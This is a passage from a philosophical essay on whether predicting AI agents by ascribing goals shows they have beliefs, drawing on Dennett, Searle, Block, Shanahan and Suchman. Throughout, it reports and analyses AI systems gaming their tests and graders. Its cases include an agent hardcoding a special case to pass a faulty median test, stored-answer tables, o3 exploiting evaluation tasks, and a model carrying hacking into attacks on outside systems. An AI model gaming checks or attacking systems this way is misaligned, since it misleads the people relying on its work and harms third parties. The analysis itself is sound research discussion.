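The reply to Nozick relies on the idea of a real pattern, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) provides a test for one. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots, all produced by a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones and then adds noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule and a list of exceptions usually takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

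Information theory gives the length of the list of exceptions. If a share q of the dots break the rule at random, the most efficient code for them takes about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

That is about 73 bits if 1 percent of the dots break the rule, 730 if 25 percent do, and the full 900 if half do, which leaves no pattern.

The calculation by Orseau and colleagues works the same way, because the negative logarithm of a probability is a code length. For the triangle that moved at random, a plain list of its moves was shorter than either the device description or the agent description, so by Dennett's test neither description revealed a pattern.

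Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. One simple rule determines the next state of every cell, so anyone who applies it can predict the whole grid perfectly. In principle, someone could build a computer out of patterns in the grid and have it play chess. Anyone who guessed that it was playing chess could predict its next move in their head by asking which move was best, without working through a few trillion cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess player is there to be found even though every cell is visible and the rule accounts for everything that happens in the grid.

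A laboratory experiment casts further doubt on the premise. Beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, describes how two physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled themselves into snake-like shapes. With a plastic bead for a head, a snake swam about, picked up loose spheres, and sped up as it grew. It looked like a hungry predator, and someone who took it for one would correctly predict that it would absorb more spheres. But the physics is completely understood. Beim Graben concludes that being predictable in this way is necessary but not sufficient for real belief.

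Dennett's account of the thermostat suggests a reply. We might grant a thermostat half a dozen beliefs, but they would hardly be about heat, because the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could give it eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. As it gained more ways of finding things out and acting on them, it would become harder to use for anything else, and its beliefs would become more specifically about the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett sees no "magic moment" at which real belief begins. On this view, the snake's hunger does very little to show that it is an agent, since it predicts only one kind of behaviour.

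This makes the premise more plausible but weakens the conclusion. The argument can then show at most that a machine has beliefs to some degree, which might be close to a thermostat's.

### Searle and beliefs that are only "as if"

The philosopher John Searle rejects the premise altogether. The dispute is over intentionality, the property of being about something. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that words have only derived intentionality, which they get from minds, while the mind's own intentionality is intrinsic. Some things have neither kind, and we merely talk as if they did. Murphy (2014) quotes Searle's examples of a thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature and a carburettor that "knows" when to adjust its mixture. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle counts intrinsic intentionality, along with consciousness,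 among the world's biological phenomena.

Searle also holds that a mental state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. If he is right, predicting a machine's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it doesn't show that it has them, however successful the predictions are. A model might change its behaviour to match every document it reads about its grader, but it would still only be acting as if it believed them.

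Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objects that nobody could apply this distinction. Suppose neuroscientists find it useful to say that one state of a spider's nervous system represents the fly's position and another represents the best route to it. For Searle, this is literally true if spiders are conscious and a figure of speech if they aren't, with nothing in between. The neuroscientists have no way of telling whether they are speaking literally or figuratively.

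Dennett also disputes a thought experiment in which doctors gradually replace a patient's failing brain with silicon chips. In one version, the patient's behaviour stays the same while their consciousness shrinks to nothing, and Searle takes this to show that the chips reproduced the behaviour but not the mind. Dennett points out that a new consciousness might be taking over the body, and that neither the doctors nor the fading patient could find out.

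These replies show that Searle hasn't provided a usable test for intrinsic intentionality, but the distinction could still be real even if nobody can tell whether a spider has it. Dennett's most effective point draws on Searle's suggestion, elsewhere in his book, that consciousness evolved because it makes organisms more flexible and creative. If so, flexible behaviour is at least some evidence of consciousness, and a Searlean can't dismiss it as irrelevant. It is weaker evidence in a machine, though, because engineers may have found another way to produce flexibility.

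### Block's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacks a similar premise about intelligence without relying on consciousness. Block imagines programmers with practically unlimited time who write out every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores them all. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the next line. It continues this way for the hour.

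The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. The example also counts against premise 1. Someone who ascribed Aunt Bertha's beliefs to the machine would predict its replies very well, so premise 1 implies that the machine has those beliefs.

Coding agents have already built small machines of this kind, such as the table of stored answers used in place of a compiler in *SpecBench*. Held-out tests exposed that table at once. Block's machine would be much harder to expose because its programmers would have stored answers to the held-out questions too.

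The obvious objection is that the machine is too big to exist. In Block's own estimate, there might be 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences. That makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter. If the claim is about what intelligence is, a merely possible counterexample refutes it.

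Dennett's *True Believers* gives a different reply, arguing that widening what a system can do by ten percent tends to multiply the internal complexity it needs. A system of limited size that copes with a huge range of situations therefore can't just store responses, and must represent the world economically. So we can learn something about a system's internals from successfully predicting its behavior. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* applies this point to language models, arguing that they can't be lookup tables because they are far smaller than the text they were trained on. This is a good reason to think they don't store everything, but they might still store the answers to particular tasks. The compiler example also shows that an agent can write such a table even if it isn't one itself.

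Block anticipated this kind of move. Anyone who says that intelligence requires producing sensible responses without an explosion in the number of stored cases has conceded that the internal workings matter, which is what Block set out to prove. Dennett could accept this without much difficulty. According to *True Believers*, his account is more than a shallow one because prediction severely constrains a believer's internal workings.

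*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers another reply to Block, arguing that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, a good enough test of behaviour would show that the machine is not intelligent.

Block and Dennett disagree more sharply about a machine that calculates the path of every particle in your body, rather than storing conversations, and uses the result to make a robot behave exactly as you would. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent, because all it does is compute particles. But Dennett is willing to treat the chess player in the Game of Life as trying to win, even though it too consists only of a simple physics that a computer works out step by step.

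I think Block's original machine refutes premise 1 as a definition of belief. It is a much weaker objection if the premise covers only machines that somebody could build, which is all the argument about AI agents needs. But the premise is then partly an empirical claim about what can produce such behaviour, so evidence from inside a particular machine could show that the premise is false of that machine.

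### How much success is enough

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a rough standard for when a hypothesis explains behaviour well. It must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and accurate enough across a wide enough range of situations, including ones that haven't occurred. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to is about as simple as gravity but predicts less, so apples have no desires. By contrast, explaining through a person's cells why they bought a cup of coffee would be far more complicated than saying they wanted coffee, and not enough better to justify the added complexity.

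The standard doesn't require exact forecasts. Dennett admits that the intentional stance can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy or which words a politician will use. In chess, it often can't pick out a single move, but it reduces a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. We also can't predict a burglar's route without knowing the building. So premise 2 can still be true even though goal ascription failed to predict where the exploits would be in the four cases from OpenAI and Anthropic.

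Reliability is a bigger problem. OpenAI's o3 exploited one of METR's tasks every time but hardly ever exploited others. Signs that a system was real changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. People also act against their stated beliefs, but we would hesitate to ascribe a belief to someone if it never affected what they did.

The strongest results come from the experiment with invented documents about graders. How often the late checkpoint of o3 broke its promise depended heavily on what it had read about its grader, and one ascription predicts the direction of the documents' effect on tasks as different as keeping promises and choosing quotation marks. But the range of situations is still narrow, and the checkpoints came from a single training run.

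Almost all of the successful predictions also involve graded tasks. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader. If it isn't just reacting to the grader as a cue, it might always want high scores but have no way to pursue them without a grader, or it might start to want them only when it is given a graded task.

A goal that operates only in some settings can still be a goal. Chess players, for example, want to checkmate their opponents only while they are playing. The test is whether the behaviour is flexible within those settings. Hacker-Opus would pass if it changed its methods to suit each grader, but that would justify ascribing only a limited goal to it. It would not show what goals the model has in ordinary conversation, or whether it has any that last beyond the task.

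### Rivals that predict equally well

Suppose one forecaster says that a coding agent wants a high score, and another says that it wants to look successful, as Redwood Research speculates. In 100 tasks, they make the same correct prediction 80 times and disagree about the other 20, with each right about 10 of those. Both are right 90 percent of the time, although they ascribe different goals to the agent.

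In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and both predict her well, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Even if Brown is right about this, Brown's interpretation isn't necessarily better overall, because Jones may have been right just as often elsewhere. Dennett holds that if there is no pattern in their mistakes that would let either of them improve, no deeper fact determines which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. Donald Davidson compares rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this understates the disagreement, because using different temperature scales doesn't lead to different predictions.

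A rival of this kind is consistent with premise 2, since both forecasters ascribe beliefs and desires to the agent and both succeed. But it casts doubt on any confident claim about which desire the agent has. Before accepting that there is no fact of the matter, researchers should look for a task where the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as one where an obviously unfinished program would get full marks.

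A configuration description, which mentions no goals, is a more serious alternative to ascribing goals than the Martians' physics. The physics is much longer than "the broker wants shares", but a configuration description can be just as short as an ascription. In the calculation about the coding agent, a rule that the system takes whichever action scores fitted the six episodes exactly as well as a desire to score did. The rule also captures the kind of regularity that the Martians miss, because it covers the agent's special case for the faulty median test however the agent writes it. If we already have this rule, ascribing the desire adds no predictive power, which was Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern.

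A rule about the actual grader predicts that the agent will do what earns points, while an ascription of belief and desire predicts that it will do what it thinks will earn them. These predictions differ when the agent is wrong about what scores. This is an answer to an interpretationist who might reply that "takes whichever action scores" only describes a desire in other words.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were wrong in this way, because they gave up full marks for fear of a check that OpenAI never ran. The rule fails here and the ascription works, although investigators found the explanation only afterwards. The documents about graders are a better test, because the researchers decided beforehand what each copy of the model would read. If the rule were extended to cover what the model had read, it would serve the same purpose as ascribing a belief.

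So even a long record of an agent's exploits is poor support for premise 2. The best support comes from cases where the agent acts on a mistake, and there are still few of those.

### What language models might believe

Lederman and Mahowald also consider the view that a language model is like a library, a tool for passing on what people have written. They call this view "bibliotechnism" and trace it to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a model's words get their meaning from human originals, as the words in a photocopy do. This seems hard to reconcile with models writing new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a new sentence can still get its meaning from human text if its words come from that text and the process that combines them reliably preserves whatever makes sentences intelligible.

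It is harder to explain how new names refer. When GPT-4 was asked to pick a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe them truthfully, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But probably nobody had ever used it for him, so the reference can't come from the training text.

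The name's reference might instead come from the people who gave feedback in training, the model's makers, the user who wrote the prompt, or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each. For instance, the user's intentions can't be essential, because the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. They think the reader is the most promising candidate, but a theory based on readers would have to explain why the same words mean nothing when the wind blows them into the sand.

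The simplest explanation is that the model intends the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. If interpretationism is true, the explanation's success is direct evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim to have proved interpretationism, only that anyone who thinks it might be true should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

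To see how much more confident, let I be the claim that interpretationism is true and B the claim that the model has beliefs. Then

P(B) = P(I) × P(B | I) + P(not I) × P(B | not I).

Suppose someone gives interpretationism a 30 percent chance of being true, and thinks the model has a 50 percent chance of having beliefs if interpretationism is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. Their overall probability that the model has beliefs is 29 percent. If the new names raise the 50 percent to 80 percent and change nothing else, the overall probability rises to 38 percent. For someone who gives interpretationism no chance, it wouldn't change. The same formula applies to gaming agents that act on false beliefs about their graders.

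The conclusion is also modest because, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires, so having them is no sign of great intelligence.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) is more cautious. He accepts that it is harmless to say a watch doesn't "realise" the clocks have changed, because nobody takes this literally enough to ask the watch to do better. People are more likely to forget that they are using shorthand when they talk about language models. Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, which only computes which words are likely to come next, from the system that engineers build around it. The bare model may compute that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is, just as predicting "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't the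 same as knowing a fact about stars.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says this claim was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and that it allows for degrees. Many readers took it to mean that language models are just predictors of text and can't have beliefs, which Shanahan says was never the intention. Shanahan thinks the word fits best when someone finds something out and then changes what they do and say. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. As engineers add vision, web access, the ability to run code and eventually a body, the word needs fewer qualifications.

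Coding agents go a good way toward meeting Shanahan's standard for belief. The agent with the faulty median test can run the tests, see that one fails and change its code, which is much like looking into the pot. Mythos 5 found signs that its target was real and carried on, so "believes" needs more qualifications for that model in that situation than for an ordinary agent fixing a bug. Any belief may also belong to the whole system rather than to the model, because it is the system that can look.

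### What follows on each view

For an interpretationist, prediction settles the question. If ascribing a wish to please the grader predicts the late o3 checkpoint's behavior better than any equally simple alternative, across enough situations, then the checkpoint has that wish, and there is nothing further to discover. By the same standard, the checkpoint would have no such wish if forecasters could predict its behavior just as well by examining only the configuration, without relying on what the model had learned about its grader.

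For a realist about inner states, successful prediction is evidence that a machine has beliefs, but it doesn't settle the question because something else might explain the success. The philosopher Jerry Fodor requires the pattern in the behaviour to match a pattern of structures in the brain, which he describes as sentences in a language of thought. Dennett thinks some version of this may be true of people but that nobody should assume it. In AI models, researchers can at least look for such structures. When Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed. A realist like Fodor should take that more seriously than any number of correct forecasts. It would not persuade Searle, who would still want to know whether the model was conscious.

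For an instrumentalist, beliefs and desires are only tools for prediction, so it is pointless to ask whether successful prediction shows that a machine is an agent. Dennett's early work often reads this way. In a passage that beim Graben quotes, Dennett says it is misplaced to wonder whether a chess computer really has beliefs, because calling it an intentional system means only that we can explain and predict its behavior by ascribing beliefs to it. *Real Patterns* is less dismissive, since it treats the patterns that such ascriptions describe as real, but Dennett declines to say there whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism. An instrumentalist can predict that the median agent will look for another route by ascribing to it a desire to pass, then read the file permissions to find out which routes are open, without deciding whether the desire exists.

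## Accounts that place agency in relations rather than in the machine

Realists, interpretationists and instrumentalists disagree about what it takes for a machine to have beliefs and desires, but they all assume we know what counts as the machine. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman questions that assumption, arguing that people draw the line between a machine and its surroundings and could draw it elsewhere. In her view, the capacity to act belongs to the whole arrangement of people and things.

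### Photocopiers, robots and anaesthetics

Suchman's work on this began with a photocopier, as *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) recounts. Customers were telling Xerox that one of its large copiers was too complicated, although its advertisement promised that they only had to press a green button. Suchman filmed scientists and engineers at Xerox's own research centre trying to use it, and they had trouble too. They were technically skilled but didn't know this copier, and Suchman concluded that no instructions could spare people the work of making sense of the machine.

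Suchman's colleagues were meanwhile building a computerised adviser for the copier, programmed with explicit goals and plans. It could detect only user actions that changed the copier's state, not anything else the user saw, said or misunderstood. The user therefore had to do most of the work of keeping the exchange going.

People also do this work for robots. Suchman (2016), in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, describes a video of passers-by talking to a robot called MERTZ in a lobby at MIT. They spoke in a slightly cartoonish way so that it could respond. Part of the robot's apparent ability to hold a conversation therefore came from the people talking to it.

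In the 2007 book, Suchman uses "agency" to mean the capacity for action, and asks how machines come to look like agents rather than whether they are. *Configuration* (Suchman 2012) offers the idea of configuration as a tool for studying this. One of its uses is to work out what a technological object consists of and where it ends. Suchman adds that drawing this boundary is part of what makes the technology an object, and not only something researchers do afterwards. For example, a leaderboard that gives one hacking rate for "GPT-5.6 Sol" treats a set of weights, some scaffolding and a choice of settings as one object.

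Suchman's *Agencies in Technology Design* discusses Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia, a clear example of a capacity that belongs to an arrangement of people and machines. As a patient goes under, the staff and their machines gradually take over the work of keeping the patient alive, and they hand it back as the patient wakes. In between, the patient, the anaesthetist and the machines could only do it together.

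### Barad's stronger claim

Suchman borrows a slogan from Karen Barad, a physicist turned feminist philosopher: "Agency is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world." In Barad's *Posthumanist Performativity* (2003), agency is something that happens, rather than something a person or thing has in the way a stone has mass. Barad also holds that separate things emerge from relations, rather than existing first and then interacting.

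The argument starts from the physicist Niels Bohr's point that measuring a particle's position requires an apparatus with fixed parts, while measuring its momentum requires one with movable parts, so no apparatus can measure both at once. As Barad reads Bohr, position therefore belongs to the particle and the apparatus together, not to the particle alone. Barad extends this beyond the laboratory and calls any separation of an object from whatever observes it a "cut".

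In the interview *Intra-actions*, Barad told Kleinman that the cut makes the individual, not the other way round. Barad's example is the slime mould, whose single cells can gather into a slug in which different cells have different roles. It is not obvious whether to call this one organism or many.

Few people would accept all this on the basis of quantum physics. Barad argues that there is no good reason to limit Bohr's point to laboratories, but anyone can copy a model's weights to another computer and check that the two files match. That makes the weights look like a fairly ordinary object. But Suchman's point about anaesthesia doesn't depend on Bohr. Someone can accept that the capacity to act depends on an arrangement and still think that the arrangement's parts existed beforehand.

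Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, place agency in relations in a different sense. They argue that it is a status people grant to one another and sometimes to machines, so it can vary with the observer and the setting. They cite an experiment in which some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent and others did not. Their view resembles interpretationism, but for Dennett a stance is justified by how well it predicts, while Timaite and Castelle ask how people actually treat the machine and what follows from that.

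### Who cheated on the median function?

Suppose the coding agent adds a special case for the faulty tenth test and gets full marks. Quite a few people and things made this possible:

- the developer, who mistyped an expected answer;
- the tests, which give a point for 3 and nothing for 2.5;
- the permissions, which let the agent change the function as it likes;
- the scaffolding, which runs the tests and feeds the failure back to the model;
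- the engineers who trained the model and rewarded code that passed tests;
- the model, which wrote the special case;
- a reviewer, who saw ten out of ten and didn't read the code.

If the developer had typed 2.5, there would have been nothing to exploit. If the reviewer had read the code, the special case would probably not have stayed in. Another model in the same position might have told the developer that the test was faulty.

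Who or what cheated depends on how many of these we count as part of the agent.

| What we count as the agent | What it did | Who or what cheated |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Produced some text | Nobody, since text by itself changes no files |
| The model and its scaffolding | Edited the function to get full marks | The coding agent |
| Those two, the tests and the permissions | Gave wrong code ten out of ten | The automated system, which misled the developer |
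| All of those and the company that trained the model | Supplied a tool that puts passing tests before being right | The company, if it knew |
| All of those, the developer and the reviewer | Delivered a function that gives a wrong median | The whole group, as far as the customer is concerned |

Each row describes the same events, and the function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 wherever we draw the boundary. But even the term "specification gaming" needs a boundary between the designer and the system. In the last row the developer is inside the boundary, so we would probably call the result shoddy work instead.

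Engineers draw these boundaries too. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an agentic system as a human user and one or more models with tools, working together in an environment that contains everything else, including other people. In one example from the paper, an agent in a simulated workplace couldn't find the user it was looking for, so it renamed another user. By the paper's definition, the person who set the task is part of the system that did this, while the renamed user is part of the environment.

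They credit the whole system, rather than the model alone, with "a type of (collective) agency", and they still treat agency as a property that comes in degrees. Timaite and Castelle reject this view as well, because they don't think anyone can locate or measure agency.

### An airline worker and a silent alert

Moving the boundary can also change whether something looks like gaming. *Practice and its Overflows* (Suchman, 2011) describes Rick, an airline worker whom Suchman's colleagues filmed in the late 1980s. Rick's job included entering the time each plane left its gate. One afternoon, Rick recorded an on-time departure at 17:15 for a flight that was still at the gate and running a couple of minutes late.

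Once it has that entry, the computer issues an alert if it doesn't receive a take-off time soon enough. Rick can prevent the alert by entering an estimate, and he routinely estimates take-off at twenty minutes after the plane leaves the gate.

Rick types convenient numbers, which make the record look good and keep the alert from going off. Suchman calls this ordinary competence, though someone who saw only Rick and the computer could call it gaming. Rick watches the plane through the window and on a video monitor, and enters the real take-off time when the pilot reports it. The airline gets roughly what it wants, although its record slightly overstates its punctuality.

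Suchman points out that the airline's schedule is used both to instruct the work and to record it. A set of tests is used in the same two ways for a coding agent, which is why an agent can satisfy the record without following the instruction.

Suchman also admits choosing where the scene begins and ends. A different study could have included the baggage handlers, the passengers or even climate change. But the choice isn't arbitrary, because Suchman can defend it by the study's purpose. A wider view makes the median agent look worse than Rick, because nobody in its case is looking out of the window, so the wrong answer goes to the customer.

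### Three claims that people run together

It is easy to slide between three claims:

1. Examining the configuration predicts specification gaming better than ascribing goals does.
2. Agency belongs to arrangements and not to machines.
3. The designers are responsible when an agent games its specification.

Someone who accepts one of them often feels entitled to the other two, but none follows from another.

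How well a method predicts behaviour does not settle where agency is located. A traffic engineer who knows where the speed bumps are can predict where cars will slow down without asking what any driver wants, yet the drivers are still agents, if anyone is. The ability to win a football match belongs to a team and not to any one player, but "they want to equalise" is a good way to predict that the goalkeeper will run forward in the last minute. So agency could be relational even if ascribing goals gave the better forecasts.

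Agency and responsibility are also separate questions. If a developer, a reviewer and a company all contributed to an exploit, knowing that they acted together doesn't tell us which of them should answer for it. Suchman says that accountability involves more than identifying an author, and asks what an arrangement does and who gains or loses by it. Those questions might lead us to the designers, but equally to the reviewer or to the customer who insisted on a deadline. Conversely, a dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone, and we can hold the owner responsible without any theory about where the dog's agency lies.

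Being able to predict harm doesn't settle who is responsible for it either. Anyone who sees an unlocked door can predict a burglary, but the householder who left it unlocked doesn't commit the burglary. And a law could make companies pay for all the damage their agents cause, even damage that nobody could have predicted from the configuration.

The claims connect if we add a premise about blame, though that premise needs its own defence. Most people blame designers more for harm they could have foreseen, so if a short audit would have found the faulty test, that counts against whoever didn't run one.

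Timaite and Castelle argue that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that models are agents, because this can shift blame from the companies to the models. Their worry about how such talk affects people is reasonable, but it doesn't bear on whether models are agents. A court could accept that a model wanted to pass its tests and still hold the company liable.

### Audits and ethnographies

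An engineer's audit and a study like Suchman's both describe a configuration. The auditor fixes the configuration's boundary at the start and makes a prediction that someone can check by running the exploit. Suchman, who isn't trying to estimate a probability, studies work that has already happened and asks how the boundary came to be where it is and whose work it hides.

Mazmanian, Cohn and Dourish (2014), in *Dynamic Reconfiguration in Planetary Exploration*, apply Suchman's idea to a NASA team that flies a spacecraft around an outer planet. Occasionally, a cosmic ray hits the commands on their way to the craft and turns a zero into a one. The craft then behaves oddly, and the engineers consider a bad file, a faulty software update or an old bug before they settle on a flipped bit. This changes how they treat the bit, from information to a physical thing that a particle can hit. One engineer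 remarked that the bits make a fairly sensitive detector of cosmic rays. The study describes well how the team's picture of its spacecraft changed, but it would not help anyone predict the next flipped bit.

Suchman argues that plans and instructions always rely on actions that they cannot fully specify. If so, any written objective will leave something out, and an agent that follows only what is written may go wrong there. This forecast is very general, and as with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, a forecaster can't use it to work out which flaw to expect.

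Suchman's approach is more useful as a reminder to ask what a boundary leaves out. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor who examined only one agent and its task would have missed the other agents it was exchanging messages with.

### Models that differ and dispositions that travel

The organisation scholars Wanda Orlikowski and Susan Scott, quoted by Mazmanian and colleagues, hold a strong version of the relational view, in which people and technologies "have no inherent properties" and acquire their capabilities only through one another. Two findings about AI agents make this hard to believe.

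Different models behave very differently in the same environment, as the Frontier Hazard Tracker's results show. A model can also keep a disposition in a new environment, as Hacker-Opus did when it went from exploiting coding tasks to attacking outside systems in simulations. The tasks and tools had changed, but the weights were the same, so it is natural to say that the disposition was in the weights.

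A relationalist can reply to both findings. Replacing the model changes the arrangement, so a different result is unsurprising. Hacker-Opus got its disposition from an earlier arrangement, which included flawed environments, their graders and the researchers who chose to train on them. Barad explicitly allows that what one set of practices has stabilised can travel to other laboratories and become part of new practices there.

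This is right about where the disposition came from, but it doesn't settle where the disposition is now. A knife sharpened on a grindstone is itself sharp, and it stays sharp in another kitchen. The relationalist can add that Hacker-Opus misbehaved only where there was a score to gain. But ordinary dispositions also appear only under certain conditions. Sugar dissolves only where there is water, and we still say that the sugar is soluble.

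The anaesthesia example supports the same conclusion. The staff, the machines and the patient together keep the patient alive, but patients react differently to the same drug. Anaesthetists ask about allergies because a patient's reaction depends partly on the patient's own properties.

The moderate claim holds, because a file of weights can't cheat until someone connects it to a task, tools and a score. But contrary to the stronger claim, the model does have properties of its own, unless "property" means something unusual.

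### Could a forecast count against the relational view?

The reply is suspicious because it fits any outcome. If a model behaves differently in a new environment, the relationalist can say that the environment is part of the agency, and if the model behaves the same, that an earlier arrangement made it so.

A more precise version can be tested. Suppose that the model and the situation each make a separate contribution to the chance of gaming:

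log-odds of gaming = (a number for the model) + (a number for the situation).

If this is right, a given change in the situation should multiply every model's odds by the same factor. In the tests where Roth and colleagues left the solution in a folder, a warning against unintended solutions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5 to 15.9 percent. This multiplied its odds by 0.36, from 0.527 to 0.189. Applying that factor to the other two models' odds gives a forecast for each.

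| Model | Rate without the warning | Forecast with the warning | Actual rate with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 23% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 25% | 59.8% |

The forecast is good for GLM-5.2 and badly wrong for Gemini. The formula needs a third number for the combination of this model with this warning, which a relationalist may well take as support for their view.

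But the relationalist's opponent can reply that Gemini may simply have a disposition to open the folder when someone warns it about unintended solutions, perhaps because the warning suggests that there are some to find. The relationalist can likewise explain the good forecast for GLM-5.2 by saying that its developers and OpenAI happened to train their models in similar ways. A table of gaming rates can be written as a list of what each model tends to do in each situation, or of what each arrangement tends to do. The numbers are the same in both lists, so no forecast of them could be evidence for one view of agency over the other.

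Someone who adjusts an agent's goals after the event has the same problem, and a relationalist can avoid it in a similar way, by saying in advance what the arrangement includes. A relationalist who includes the tasks, tools, permissions and instructions but leaves out the weights should expect different models to behave alike, but the models behave differently. Including the weights makes the account consistent with that result, but it predicts nothing until the relationalist specifies how the parts combine, and any test is then a test of that particular formula.

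Barad's view would be even harder to prove wrong. Barad holds that relations constrain what happens without determining it, and that the future is "radically open at every turn", so we should expect forecasts to fail sometimes.

Suchman has a better defence, which is that configuration is meant as a tool to think with, not a hypothesis about what machines will do. Suchman declines to argue about machine agency from first principles. It is fair to judge such a tool by whether it helps people notice, for example, that a reviewer didn't read the code. But people who defend the relational view this way can't also count successful audits as evidence for it, because an exploit that an audit uncovers will work whether agency belongs to the model, the arrangement or neither.
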